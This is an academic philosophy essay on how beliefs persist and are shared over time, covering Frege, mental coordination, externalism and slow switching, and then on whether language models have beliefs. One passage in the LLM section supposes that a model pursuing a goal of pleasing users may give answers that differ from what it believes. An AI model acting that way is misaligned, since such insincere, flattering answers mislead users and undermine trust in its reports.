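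The puzzles about containment no longer arise. Anna's belief that the Frenchman admires the hostess includes a representation of each of them, and each is coordinated with other representations of the same person. Her desire to talk to him can be coordinated with her belief about where he is. Coordination also doesn't have to be transitive. Goodman and Gray quote an example from the philosopher Ángel Pinillos, in which astronomers debate whether to investigate both Hesperus and Phosphorus, discover that they are the same, and send probes "there". On Pinillos's view, "there" is coordinated with each name, but the names are not coordinated with each other. Goodman and Gray leave open whether he is right, but if he is, merging needs no special treatment.

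### Coordination over time

In their later paper, Goodman and Gray extend the account to thoughts at different times. Let C₁ and C₂ be collections of coordinated representations at t₁ and t₂. Members of C₁ are coordinated with members of C₂ only if a sufficient proportion of C₂ came from C₁ through an "object-directed update process". This is a process that makes it no accident if the information behind both collections comes from one object.

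Keeping one's eyes on someone is such a process. So is learning his name while watching him, because people are normally sensitive to whether the name belongs to the person they are looking at. Remembering him also counts, even if the brain is constantly rebuilding the memory, and so does inferring something new from what one already believes. Anna's homesickness does not count, because it could have led her to any man on the balcony, and it would have been an accident if he was the man from the bar.

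The thinker doesn't need to keep any particular belief about the object. Someone could watch a strange thing pass by, constantly changing shape and colour, and give up everything they first believed about it, yet their thoughts about it would still be coordinated. To keep believing that the man is French, Anna must keep the predicate "is French" as well as coordinated thoughts about him.

The process can also work despite some errors. A birdwatcher who is following one bird in a flock may glance at another and come to believe that the first has a red tail. Her belief is still about the first bird, although the information came from the second. Goodman and Gray require only a "sufficient proportion" because a few stray beliefs like this, or even beliefs that come from nowhere, should not break the link. They don't say how much is sufficient, and accept that in some cases it may be vague whether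 a person still believes the same thing. If Anna followed the man for most of the evening but mixed him up with his brother for twenty minutes, it isn't obvious that there is an exact answer.

Coordination gives us a way to say when a new belief conflicts with an old one. Goodman and Gray start from the idea that people should not change their minds capriciously. Their first attempt to state it mentions only the object and the property:

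Under the *referential norm*, if S believes at t₁ that o is F, and gains no relevant information between t₁ and t₂, then S should not believe at t₂ that o is not F.

Anna believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and that Mary Ann Evans did not. Suppose she goes to bed on Monday with both beliefs and gets up on Tuesday with both. Let o be the woman and F the property of having written the book. On Monday Anna believed that o was F, because of what she believed about "George Eliot". On Tuesday she believes that o is not F, because of what she believes about "Mary Ann Evans". She learned nothing in the night, so she has broken the norm. But she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Goodman and Gray therefore revise it:

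Under the *coordination-based norm*, if S believes at t₁ that o is F and gains no relevant information between t₁ and t₂, then S should not use a representation coordinated with the one S used at t₁ to believe at t₂ that o is not F.

Anna has done nothing wrong under the revised norm, because her two coordinated beliefs, both about "George Eliot", agree. Monday's belief about "George Eliot" and Tuesday's belief about "Mary Ann Evans" still ascribe opposite properties to one woman, but they aren't coordinated. Anna would have broken the norm if she had woken up convinced, for no reason, that George Eliot did not write *Middlemarch*.

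The case shows that the norm needs something finer than reference, but not that coordination is better than sense, since a Fregean could get the same verdicts by requiring the same sense. Coordination also offers a way to avoid the circularity that Dokic found in extending Frege's criterion over time, because we can examine how the later belief came from the earlier one without first deciding whether the thinker changed their mind.

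The revised norm is still a sketch. It allows Anna to go from belief to doubt for no reason, because someone in doubt does not believe that o is not F. It may also be too strict about people who find a mistake in their own reasoning, unless finding the mistake counts as gaining information.

Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of this kind, because they think what it is rational to believe depends only on one's present perspective. Titelbaum (2015), in *Continuing on*, suggests that changing one's beliefs while the evidence stays the same is a fault because it undermines reasoning, which takes time. Anna could not have worked out whether the bakery would be closed on the day of Ben's party if she had dropped her first premise while trying to remember the date. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs their earlier evidence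 supported even when their remaining evidence no longer supports them. One of his reasons is that abandoning such beliefs would foreseeably make people less accurate.

### Having a new belief and changing one's mind

People can come to disbelieve something they once believed without changing their minds about it. Christoph Hoerl has tried to say what the difference is, taking up Kaplan's suggestion that we could approach cognitive dynamics by studying changes of mind. Hoerl argues that a person is able to change her mind only if there are occasions on which three conditions hold:

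1. She believed of something that it was F, and now believes of it that it is not F.
2. She stopped believing that it was F before she started believing that it was not F.
3. She knows that the first two conditions hold.

Suppose Anna still believes on Friday that the bakery is closed all March, and Ben tells her that the notice was a year out of date. She gives up her belief, concludes that the bakery is open and says, "I was wrong." All three conditions hold. Suppose instead that she forgot the notice on Tuesday, and Ben mentions on Friday that the bakery is open all March. The first two conditions hold, but she has no idea that she ever thought otherwise. She has a different belief from the one she had on Monday, but she has not changed her mind in Hoerl's sense.

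The condition about stopping first excludes people like Kripke's Pierre, who added a second belief about London without giving up the first.

The condition about knowledge has the largest consequence. If Anna knows that she has changed her mind, she must know that what she now rejects is what she used to believe. Hoerl concludes that a thinker must sometimes be able to know that her present thought is the same as an earlier one. Perry's causal path, by contrast, could exist without Anna knowing anything about it. Goodman and Gray say in a note that, in sophisticated cases, a thinker's beliefs about whether her thoughts concern the same object may help to coordinate those thoughts, but they set such cases aside.

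The two accounts can be combined if they explain different things. A small child follows a bird across a garden and takes it for a crow, then sees that it is a blackbird. The child has replaced one belief with another that conflicts with it. Coordination explains why the two beliefs conflict, even if the child is too young to think about having been wrong. Anna can also ask why she was wrong on Monday, but to do that she has to know what she believed then.

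## Sharing a thought with other people and in other surroundings

When Ben told Anna that the notice was out of date, he could change her mind only if he was denying what she believed. Two people must be able to have thoughts with the same content, a requirement philosophers call publicity. Agreement and disagreement both seem to require this, because people who agree accept the same thing, and when they disagree, one accepts what the other rejects. And if Ben takes Anna's word that the bakery is closed, he seems to believe what she believed.

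Frege argued for publicity in the 1890s, in a passage quoted in Prosser's *The Dynamics and Communication of Concepts* (2001). If each of us attached a private thought to "2 × 2 = 4", one person could assert it and another deny it without contradicting each other. Their dispute would be "like a war between ourselves and the inhabitants of Mars". A few years earlier, Frege had been less strict. He had allowed that one speaker might think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira, provided they meant the same man.

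Frege's argument from contradiction doesn't refute his earlier view. If two people mean the same man, and one says that he died in Athens while the other says that he didn't, they can't both be right, however they think of him. But they may not know that they disagree. Suppose Anna says that George Eliot was a great novelist, and a friend says that Mary Ann Evans never wrote a decent novel. One of them is wrong, but neither can answer the other until somebody mentions that George Eliot was Evans's pen name. Usually, though, we see at once that someone has contradicted us, and a shared reference alone doesn't explain how.

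### Concepts and the inferences people make with them

Philosophers here use "concept" to mean a component of a thought, such as the part of Anna's belief that she expresses with "bakery". On one popular view, the inferences people make with a concept determine which concept it is. Anyone who has the concept of a bakery will infer from "that's a bakery" that the place makes bread. Anna also infers that it opens before eight. Ben doesn't infer this, because he once worked in a bakery that opened at noon.

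We can say that the inference about bread helps fix the concept, while the one about opening hours is just something Anna believes, only if we can separate what is true because of the meanings of words from what is true because of how things are. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody had managed to do this. If inferences fix concepts and no inference is special, then every inference counts. This view is called holism.

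Let I(x,c,t) be the set of all the inferences that person x is disposed to make with concept c at time t. According to the strictest holism, x's concept c at t₁ is the same as y's concept d at t₂ only if

I(x,c,t₁) = I(y,d,t₂).

Anna and Ben don't meet this condition, because they disagree about opening hours. The condition also implies that nobody could keep a belief for long. If Anna learns on Tuesday that the bakery buys its flour in Kent, she can make inferences that she couldn't make on Monday. Her belief that the bakery is closed would therefore have a new content, although she has learned nothing about the closure.

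Some holists are less strict. Prosser contrasts Thomas Kuhn's view that a major change of theory changes all our concepts with a milder view that it changes only our concepts of unobservable things, such as electrons. On the milder view, our concept of a cow stays the same when physicists make a discovery.

Defenders of holism usually reply that people need only similar contents, not identical ones. If Anna and Ben each make a hundred inferences about bakeries and have ninety-five in common, they will understand each other well enough to talk about bakeries. This describes everyday understanding sensibly, but it is hard to say which inferences they share. Anna and Ben both infer "it makes bread" only if they share the concept of bread, and a holist has to say that their concepts of bread are also merely similar. Measuring that similarity would require further shared inferences, which raise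 the same problem. Holists can stop the regress by comparing what people's concepts refer to, or which situations prompt people to use them, but then similarity of content depends heavily on something other than inference.

Similarity also fades over time. If Anna's concept changes a little every year, it will always resemble last year's but may hardly resemble the original after fifty years. A holist could accept this and say that her belief at seventy merely descends from her belief at twenty through a series of similar ones. Defenders of mental files said much the same about files. This position is coherent, but a holist who takes it can no longer say that Anna has believed one thing all along.

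### Keeping a concept by keeping hold of its object

Atomists about concepts deny that a person needs any particular inferences to have a given concept. Prosser defends atomism with a principle about rationality. Let S(a) and S(b) be simple sentences that differ only in the terms *a* and *b*. If accepting S(a) can make it irrational to reject S(b), without the help of any further thought, then *a* and *b* express the same concept.

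In Prosser's example, a feral cat comes into the garden of someone who lives on an island with only three cats. The person watches it and thinks, "That feral cat is younger than the cat next door." Still watching, they notice two black spots on its tail, which neither of the other cats has. After the cat leaves, they go on thinking of it as the one with the spots, and later they name it Fergal. It would then be irrational for them to deny, without a reason, that Fergal is younger than the cat next door.

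As in Prosser's later argument about "here" and "there", the person doesn't rely on a premise linking the two ways of thinking about the cat. They noticed the spots on the cat while they were watching it, so they could never have wondered whether it was the same one. Prosser concludes that the person had one concept throughout, although their way of picking out the cat changed from sight to memory. The concept lasts as long as a "referential episode", Prosser's term for an unbroken period in which a thinker can refer to a thing and takes for granted that it is the same thing. As with a mental file, every belief about the cat could change in that time. But if the cat had run off before the person could recognise it again, the concept would have ended.

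The same account applies to changes of theory. Physicists can replace everything they believe about electrons and keep the concept, as long as they still identify electrons in some way, for instance as the particles that pass in an electric spark.

Atomism looks less plausible for a concept like bachelor, because it seems that nobody has it without being ready to infer that bachelors are unmarried. Prosser, following Fodor, answers that the inference seems compulsory because checking whether a man is unmarried is the only way to find out whether he is a bachelor. That is a fact about how we recognise bachelors, and it needn't be part of what makes the concept the one it is. The answer explains why the inference is so hard to resist, though some will feel that it doesn't address what having the concept requires.

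An atomist also has to say when two people share a concept. Fodor required concepts to be public, but he later conceded that there may be no fact about whether one person's thought that Cicero is wet matches another person's thought that Cicero is wet or that other person's thought that Tully is wet. Prosser tries to improve on this by extending referential episodes to whole communities. Ben might hear the name "Fergal" from a neighbour and use it for whatever the neighbour uses it for. He then joins a practice of using the name without needing a theory about what the neighbour means by it, whereas someone decoding a foreign language needs such a theory and can always reasonably doubt it.

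On this account, Ben and the neighbour share a concept if her belief that Fergal is old could make it irrational for him to believe otherwise, without any premise about what her words mean. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Ben may have good reason to think she is wrong. But he can see that they disagree without a premise about her words, and shared reference did not explain this feature of ordinary disagreement.

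### Twin Earth and arthritis

Ben can talk about Fergal without being able to recognise him. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms, because they rely on others who can tell the difference. Externalists about content conclude from cases like this that what a person thinks depends partly on their surroundings.

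The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes Putnam's best-known case, which concerns a planet called Twin Earth. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes exactly like water. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, if we ignore the water in their bodies. Neither man knows any chemistry.

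1. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and Twin Oscar's refers to XYZ.
2. If two words refer to different things, they differ in meaning.
3. So the two men mean different things by "water".
4. They are internally alike.
5. So what is inside a speaker doesn't settle what the speaker means.

Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, and Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water.

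Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, reached a similar conclusion without imagining another planet. In his example, a man has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. The man accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

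Burge asks us to imagine that the man had lived through the same physical events, heard the same words and felt the same pains, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis. It is hard to see how the man could have picked up the notion of arthritis there, so he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or even in his wrists. His beliefs differ in content, although only other people's use of a word has changed.

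Burge can take the actual patient's conversation with the doctor at face value, as one in which the doctor corrected a false belief. Externalism therefore fits well with publicity, because it allows people to share a concept even when one of them has misunderstood it. An opponent can say that the patient had his own concept, which covered ailments of the thigh, and that the doctor only taught him how to use a word, but this implies that the two never disagreed about his thigh.

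Some philosophers reject these thought experiments. Others accept them but think there is also a "narrow" kind of content that surroundings don't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, in which narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents, much as Kaplan's characters are functions from contexts to contents. For "water", the function would give H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Oscar and his twin then share a narrow content, but neither would be asserting that content if he said that the water was cold.

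### Moving without noticing

Burge later described a case in which one person lives on both planets. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. He wakes in what looks like his own bed and carries on as usual. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, so he is wrong when he calls a glass of XYZ water. But after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with the locals, externalists generally agree, his word refers to XYZ. The content of the thoughts he expresses with "water" has changed without his noticing. Philosophers call the case slow switching because the change takes years.

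It is unclear exactly when this happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Jane Heal points out that in his first few days on the new planet, Oscar would explain what he meant by "water" with examples from both planets, such as last week's bath on Earth and the glass now in front of him. She suggests that the switch happens once samples from the new planet have become his standard for what counts as water.

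Now suppose that Oscar thought on Earth, at t₁, that water is delicious. Years later, at t₂, he says, "I used to think that water was delicious." Paul Boghossian used this situation in 1989 to argue that, if externalism is true, Oscar never knew what he was thinking:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, then whatever he knew at t₁ he still knows at t₂.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. At t₂, he doesn't know that he had a thought about water (H₂O) at t₁.
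4. So he didn't know it at t₁ either.

The third step is supposed to follow from the switch, because by t₂ Oscar's "water" thoughts are about XYZ and he cannot tell by reflection that his earlier ones weren't. But people seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings, so Boghossian's conclusion would be a strong objection to externalism.

One reply is that the first step is false, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. In a standard example, a driver knows that there is a barn by the road, then enters a district full of fake barns. The driver has forgotten nothing, but when they look at a real barn there, they may no longer know that it is one. The switch might make Oscar lose knowledge in a similar way.

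Burge had already argued that people can't be wrong when they judge, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", because making the judgment involves thinking the thought. So Oscar knows at t₁ what he is thinking, but as Bernecker (2025) points out in *Remembering Memory*, this argument covers only a thought someone is having at the time. For past thoughts, Burge's reply appeals to preservative memory. When memory works properly, it keeps the earlier content available, so at t₂ Oscar can again think the thought he had on Earth. If he has forgotten nothing, he still knows what he thought, even though he can't distinguish it from the corresponding thought about XYZ, and the third step is therefore false.

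According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?*, Burge holds that the memory we use in deductive reasoning and the processes we use to understand one another both preserve beliefs without adding to their justification. If he is right, memory preserves Anna's belief about the bakery until Thursday, and communication preserves it in the same way when she tells Ben.

### What Oscar remembers

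Peter Ludlow took the opposite view of memory, though he later gave it up. He held that Oscar's memories change in content along with his other thoughts, and that this is useful. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, it helps him that this memory is now about XYZ, which is equally dangerous.

This works less well when Oscar remembers his own past. If the content has changed, "I used to think that water was delicious" now means that as a child he thought XYZ was delicious, though he had never come across it then. A true memory has become false during his ordinary life. Anthony Brueckner argued that this would itself be a kind of forgetting, in which case the second step of Boghossian's argument fails instead.

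Heal shows how hard it is to tell from Oscar's remarks what he means by "water". Suppose he says that water is all he drinks now, but that years ago he drank it with gin. He is talking about the same drink in both halves of the sentence. We could start from the glass in his hand and conclude that he means XYZ throughout, or start from his memory of the gin and conclude that he means H₂O throughout. Heal thinks the better reading may depend on our purposes.

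Sanford Goldberg tentatively suggests that we should normally interpret Oscar by his present surroundings. We can make an exception when he means to report a particular event that happened on Earth and would reject the Twin Earth reading if he learned about the switch. This seems roughly right, and it suggests that Burge's account suits memories of particular occasions and past thoughts, while Ludlow's suits general lessons such as the one about drowning. Bernecker requires only that a memory's content be similar to the original, and explains similarity in terms of entailment. Even that modest standard counts against a complete change of content, since "H₂O is delicious" and "XYZ is delicious" don't seem to entail each other.

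Burge still has to explain how a brain could preserve a content while its owner's words change their meaning. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* proposes that some thoughts work like the "it" in "Anna bought a loaf and ate it", which takes its reference from "a loaf". Oscar's memory would get its content from the thought he had on Earth, whatever "water" means to him now. Valente treated "that day" in a similar way. The anaphora paper is partly a response to David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, who argue that memory reconstructs the past rather than storing it. Goodman and Gray allowed that a memory the brain keeps rebuilding can still be about its original object, but the rebuilding would have to depend on the earlier thought in the right way.

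### Whether reflection can show that two thoughts match

If memory preserves at least some of Oscar's old thoughts, he now has two concepts that he expresses with one word and can't tell apart. That affects his reasoning:

Water filled the lake where I learned to swim.
Water fills this glass.
So the lake and the glass contained the same liquid.

If his memory has preserved the thought about the lake, "water" means H₂O in the first line and XYZ in the second, and the conclusion doesn't follow. If his memory has shifted, the conclusion follows but the first line is false, since there was no XYZ in the lake. Checking his reasoning won't help him find out which mistake he has made. He takes for granted that both lines are about the same liquid, just as someone who had never left home would.

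This is a problem for anyone who wants to define sameness of content by what seems the same to the thinker. Prosser considers a simpler case, in which someone swaps the object a person is looking at and the person, not noticing, goes on thinking "that". Prosser concludes that taking the reference to be the same guarantees a single concept only if the reference really is the same. After the swap, the thinker may have no definite thought, because the memory and the perception refer to different objects. Oscar could be in that position during his first weeks on Twin Earth.

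People can still sometimes know that they are thinking the same thing as before. Many epistemologists hold that to know something, we need to rule out only the relevant ways we might be wrong. A driver can know that there is a barn by the road without checking whether it is a fake, if there are no fakes in the area. Similarly, Anna can know on Friday that what she now rejects is what she believed on Monday, because nobody has moved her to another planet. Hoerl's requirement that people sometimes know they have changed their minds can therefore be met, but such knowledge depends on their surroundings as well as on their powers of reflection.

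Switches may also be more common than the science-fiction examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ludlow's observation that "pragmatism" names similar but distinct doctrines in different philosophical circles, so a philosopher who moves between them could change topic without realising it. It also notes that "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings between British and American English. An American who moves to London knowing little about either vegetable might gradually pick up the local usage. If she says after ten years that she has never liked endive, she may be remembering one vegetable and refusing another, and she would need evidence beyond her own memory, such as old photographs of her meals, to find out.

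## Whether a language model qualifies as a believer

Putnam described speakers who use the words "elm" and "beech" but can't tell the trees apart. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position with every word it produces. Before asking whether such a model believes that elms lose their leaves in winter, we need to know whether any of its words are about elms. Even if they are, the model may have no state that counts as a belief.

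### Borrowed reference

The usual reason for doubt, as Millière and Buckner explain, is Stevan Harnad's "grounding problem" of 1990. Nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each entry would lead only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate one of them, though it has never seen a tree. If one of them then invented a catapult and described it, Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what the new messages were about.

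Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no firm view about the octopus, but they doubt that its inability to see the islands settles the question. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see, and a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about whatever was producing the messages.

Other philosophers reply that reference doesn't depend on what the speaker knows. Saul Kripke noticed that someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is still talking about Einstein. The speaker got the name from somebody, who got it from somebody else, in a chain that leads back to Einstein. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of our linguistic community.

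But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for whoever the previous speaker used it for, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch answers that design can replace intention, because engineers build models to keep using words as the training texts use them, which secures the continuity Kripke wanted. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses those texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone who counted how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would be using Kant's sentences in the same way, and what Kant meant by them would make no difference.

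Wheeler still thinks a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers. A thermostat can likewise display a true sentence about the temperature without intending to. On this view, a duplicate of a model that formed by accident would have neither designers nor training texts, so its output would be neither true nor false.

Wheeler describes training accurately, but this doesn't show that the chain is broken. A model produces "Einstein" in certain places because people wrote the name in similar places when talking about Einstein. Counting "and" discards nearly everything about how Kant used his words, but training preserves much about how people used theirs. Jessica Pepp drops Kripke's requirement altogether, arguing from children's speech and involuntary uses of names that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name's reference. If she is right,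 the absence of intentions in training doesn't stop a model's names from referring.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a system without a mind could produce new, meaningful sentences. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word on a photocopy of the page, even if the page had blown into a faulty copier. They call the photocopied word's reference derivative, and reserve "basic" reference for the words of something that has beliefs, desires and intentions.

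A language model doesn't copy whole pages, so Lederman and Mahowald compare it with simpler machines. One picks single words at random from human texts and prints them in a row. Each word keeps its meaning, but the row isn't a sentence, even in the rare case where it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Another machine takes a human-written sentence and replaces the name in it. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. A language model reliably preserves something more general, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. It produces sentences that make sense because its training texts make sense, and it would presumably produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. Intelligibility requires more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the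 blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense.

If this is right, a model could write an encyclopedia of true sentences without believing any of them.

### Names that a model introduces

Lederman and Mahowald defend the view that models are only tools for passing on text, which they call "bibliotechnism", but they also describe a problem for it. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have inherited the reference from its training texts.

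Lederman and Mahowald add a harder case, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, and both the names and the parts are new. They expected models to be able to do this, and asked what would follow if they could.

A bibliotechnist has to find some human intentions from which the new names could get their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

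- People rate a model's answers during its later training. But models that have not had this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The builders may have intended all the model's words to mean something, just as the maker of a thermometer intends it to register temperatures that nobody has thought of. But one team could build a model for conversation and another could build the same model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first team's model could introduce a name.
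- The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the answer describes. But a random process could feed the model the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- Readers may give the name its meaning by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but it has to explain why a sentence that the wind happens to write in sand means nothing, although people can read it just as easily.

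The objections about builders and users depend on our reactions to unusual cases. A bibliotechnist could say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody when the request is an accident, and to Robespierre when a person has asked for a real figure under a false name. That seems a minor concession. The picture example is harder to explain this way, because the user doesn't know in advance what there will be to name.

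Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. That supposition also predicts how the model would answer further questions, such as where Marion Starlight was born. Pepp suggests something in between, a primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, which doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

Whichever explanation is right, something can produce meaningful words without having beliefs, as a photocopier does. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that having beliefs doesn't depend on producing meaningful words either, since someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language has many beliefs, whether or not the sentences they say are meaningful.

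### The case against speaking of belief

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, argues for caution in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob knows that a person asked him, wants to inform her, and could look at a map if she doubted him. The model at the core of the chatbot computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan holds that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A system might know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", for instance, but the resulting phrase doesn't state a fact. He accepts saying that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

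Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the "bare-bones" model from the chatbot built around it. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the chatbot has beliefs, but that a simple chatbot has none because it can't check what it says against the world. A person who is asked whether a pot is full of water, for example, can go and look, and then change their answer. He regards situations like this as the original setting for the word "belief".

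In the same note he denies that he was making a claim about what models really are. When he writes that they don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit a model's output, even where it would suit the same words from a person. The word becomes more suitable as engineers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and eventually a robot body.

Some of Shanahan's critics give good replies to the view that prediction rules out belief, but Shanahan says he doesn't hold that stronger view. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski observe that calling a model a next-token predictor already goes beyond calling it a number cruncher, and argue that the same kind of reasoning should take us further still. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for mistaking the objective that shaped a system for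 a full account of what the system does.

His requirement about checking is harder to dismiss, though many current systems partly meet it. A chatbot with web search can check the map of central Africa much as Bob can. One that can examine a photograph can find out whether the pot is full.

The philosopher Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, argues that believers must be able to change their beliefs in the face of strong counter-evidence, because they are obliged to do so and nobody is obliged to do what they can't. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which might seem to rule out beliefs, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model adapts to corrections and examples in its context. They accept that, on Helton's argument, it might then have occurrent beliefs in its activations but no standing beliefs in its weights.

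### Representations, and what a model does with them

On the representationalist view, the important question is whether a model has internal states that represent the world and play the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that models meet all of them:

- The states must carry information. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the position on the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.
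- They must affect what the system does. When the researchers altered those activations to fit a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.
- They must take part in something like ordinary reasoning. A model that was learning clock arithmetic began by memorising the answers, and later developed a general method that also worked on new sums.
- Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent. GPT-3 received examples of grids that contained a single 1 among 0s, with the words for northerly and easterly positions. It could then give the right words for southerly and westerly ones, even when the researchers rotated the grid.
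- They must come from a process of selection. Training plays this part, because it keeps the states that improve the model's performance.

This is good evidence that models represent some things, though much of it concerns small, artificial domains. Even in those domains, the representations may not form a unified whole. Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules that sometimes conflict.

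To have beliefs, a model must also use its representations to guide what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models meet this condition. They don't see it as a problem that most models act only by producing text, since a person who did everything by text could obviously have beliefs. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT proposed more generous splits after it had played the other role. Coding agents give stronger evidence, because they break a large task into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But users set these agents' goals, and it is unclear whether the influences on their behaviour form a coherent set of desires.

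Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious difficulty is instability. A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. They offer two possible responses. One is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and gives different answers because it doesn't always output what it believes. The second response needs independent support, because if we can explain every conflict between answers as insincerity, no behaviour could count against the claim that models have beliefs.

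### Belief by interpretation and by disposition

Interpretationism, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman stated it in 2025, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). An interpretationist therefore doesn't need to look inside a language model to decide whether it has beliefs.

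"Sufficiently well" has to be defined so that apples don't count as believers. Lederman and Mahowald point out that gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts more. By contrast, when a woman buys a coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be far more complicated than one in terms of what she wants and believes, and not much more accurate.

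Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply interpretationism to "language agents", programs that use a language model to run a simulated character with a memory and goals. One character's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, and they think its behaviour is the kind that interpretationists explain by beliefs and desires. If so, the character is, in Dennett's words, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

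Many philosophers reject interpretationism, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that their evidence should still affect anyone who gives it some chance of being right. Let I be interpretationism and B the claim that a model has beliefs. Then

P(B) = P(B | I) P(I) + P(B | not I) P(not I).

Suppose someone thinks that interpretationism has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the naming cases raise their P(B | I) from 0.5 to 0.8. If nothing else changes, P(B) rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or nine percentage points. The argument works, but it can't raise P(B) much for someone who doubts interpretationism.

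Dispositionalists also judge belief from the outside, though they may consider more than behaviour. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines something made of solid balsa wood that would always act like a person who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. On a purely behavioural view, it would share that person's belief. His own view also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. Something that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be a borderline believer at best, because it would lack an important part of the usual pattern.

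He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, and to want to talk about what these systems "think" in the meantime. For that purpose he introduces the term "belief*", which doesn't require consciousness. A language model has the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it consistently gives that answer when asked, and its other answers generally fit with it when the fact is relevant.

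David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that works like a belief, whether or not it is a mental state. An interpretationist will probably think that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can accept that a model has quasi-beliefs but deny that it believes anything. Both can therefore use the term to discuss the same evidence, but they still need evidence that a model has quasi-beliefs.

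### Conflicting answers

Some evidence suggests that language models don't qualify as believers. Smolin and Wilder cite Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026), who argue that models' stated probabilities don't consistently obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that the chance of a patient having a disease and the chance of not having it must add up to 1. Smolin and Wilder also cite Arka Pal and colleagues (2025), who argue that the confidence models express doesn't match what they do. For example, a model might give an event a 60 per cent chance and then turn down a bet on it at two to one.

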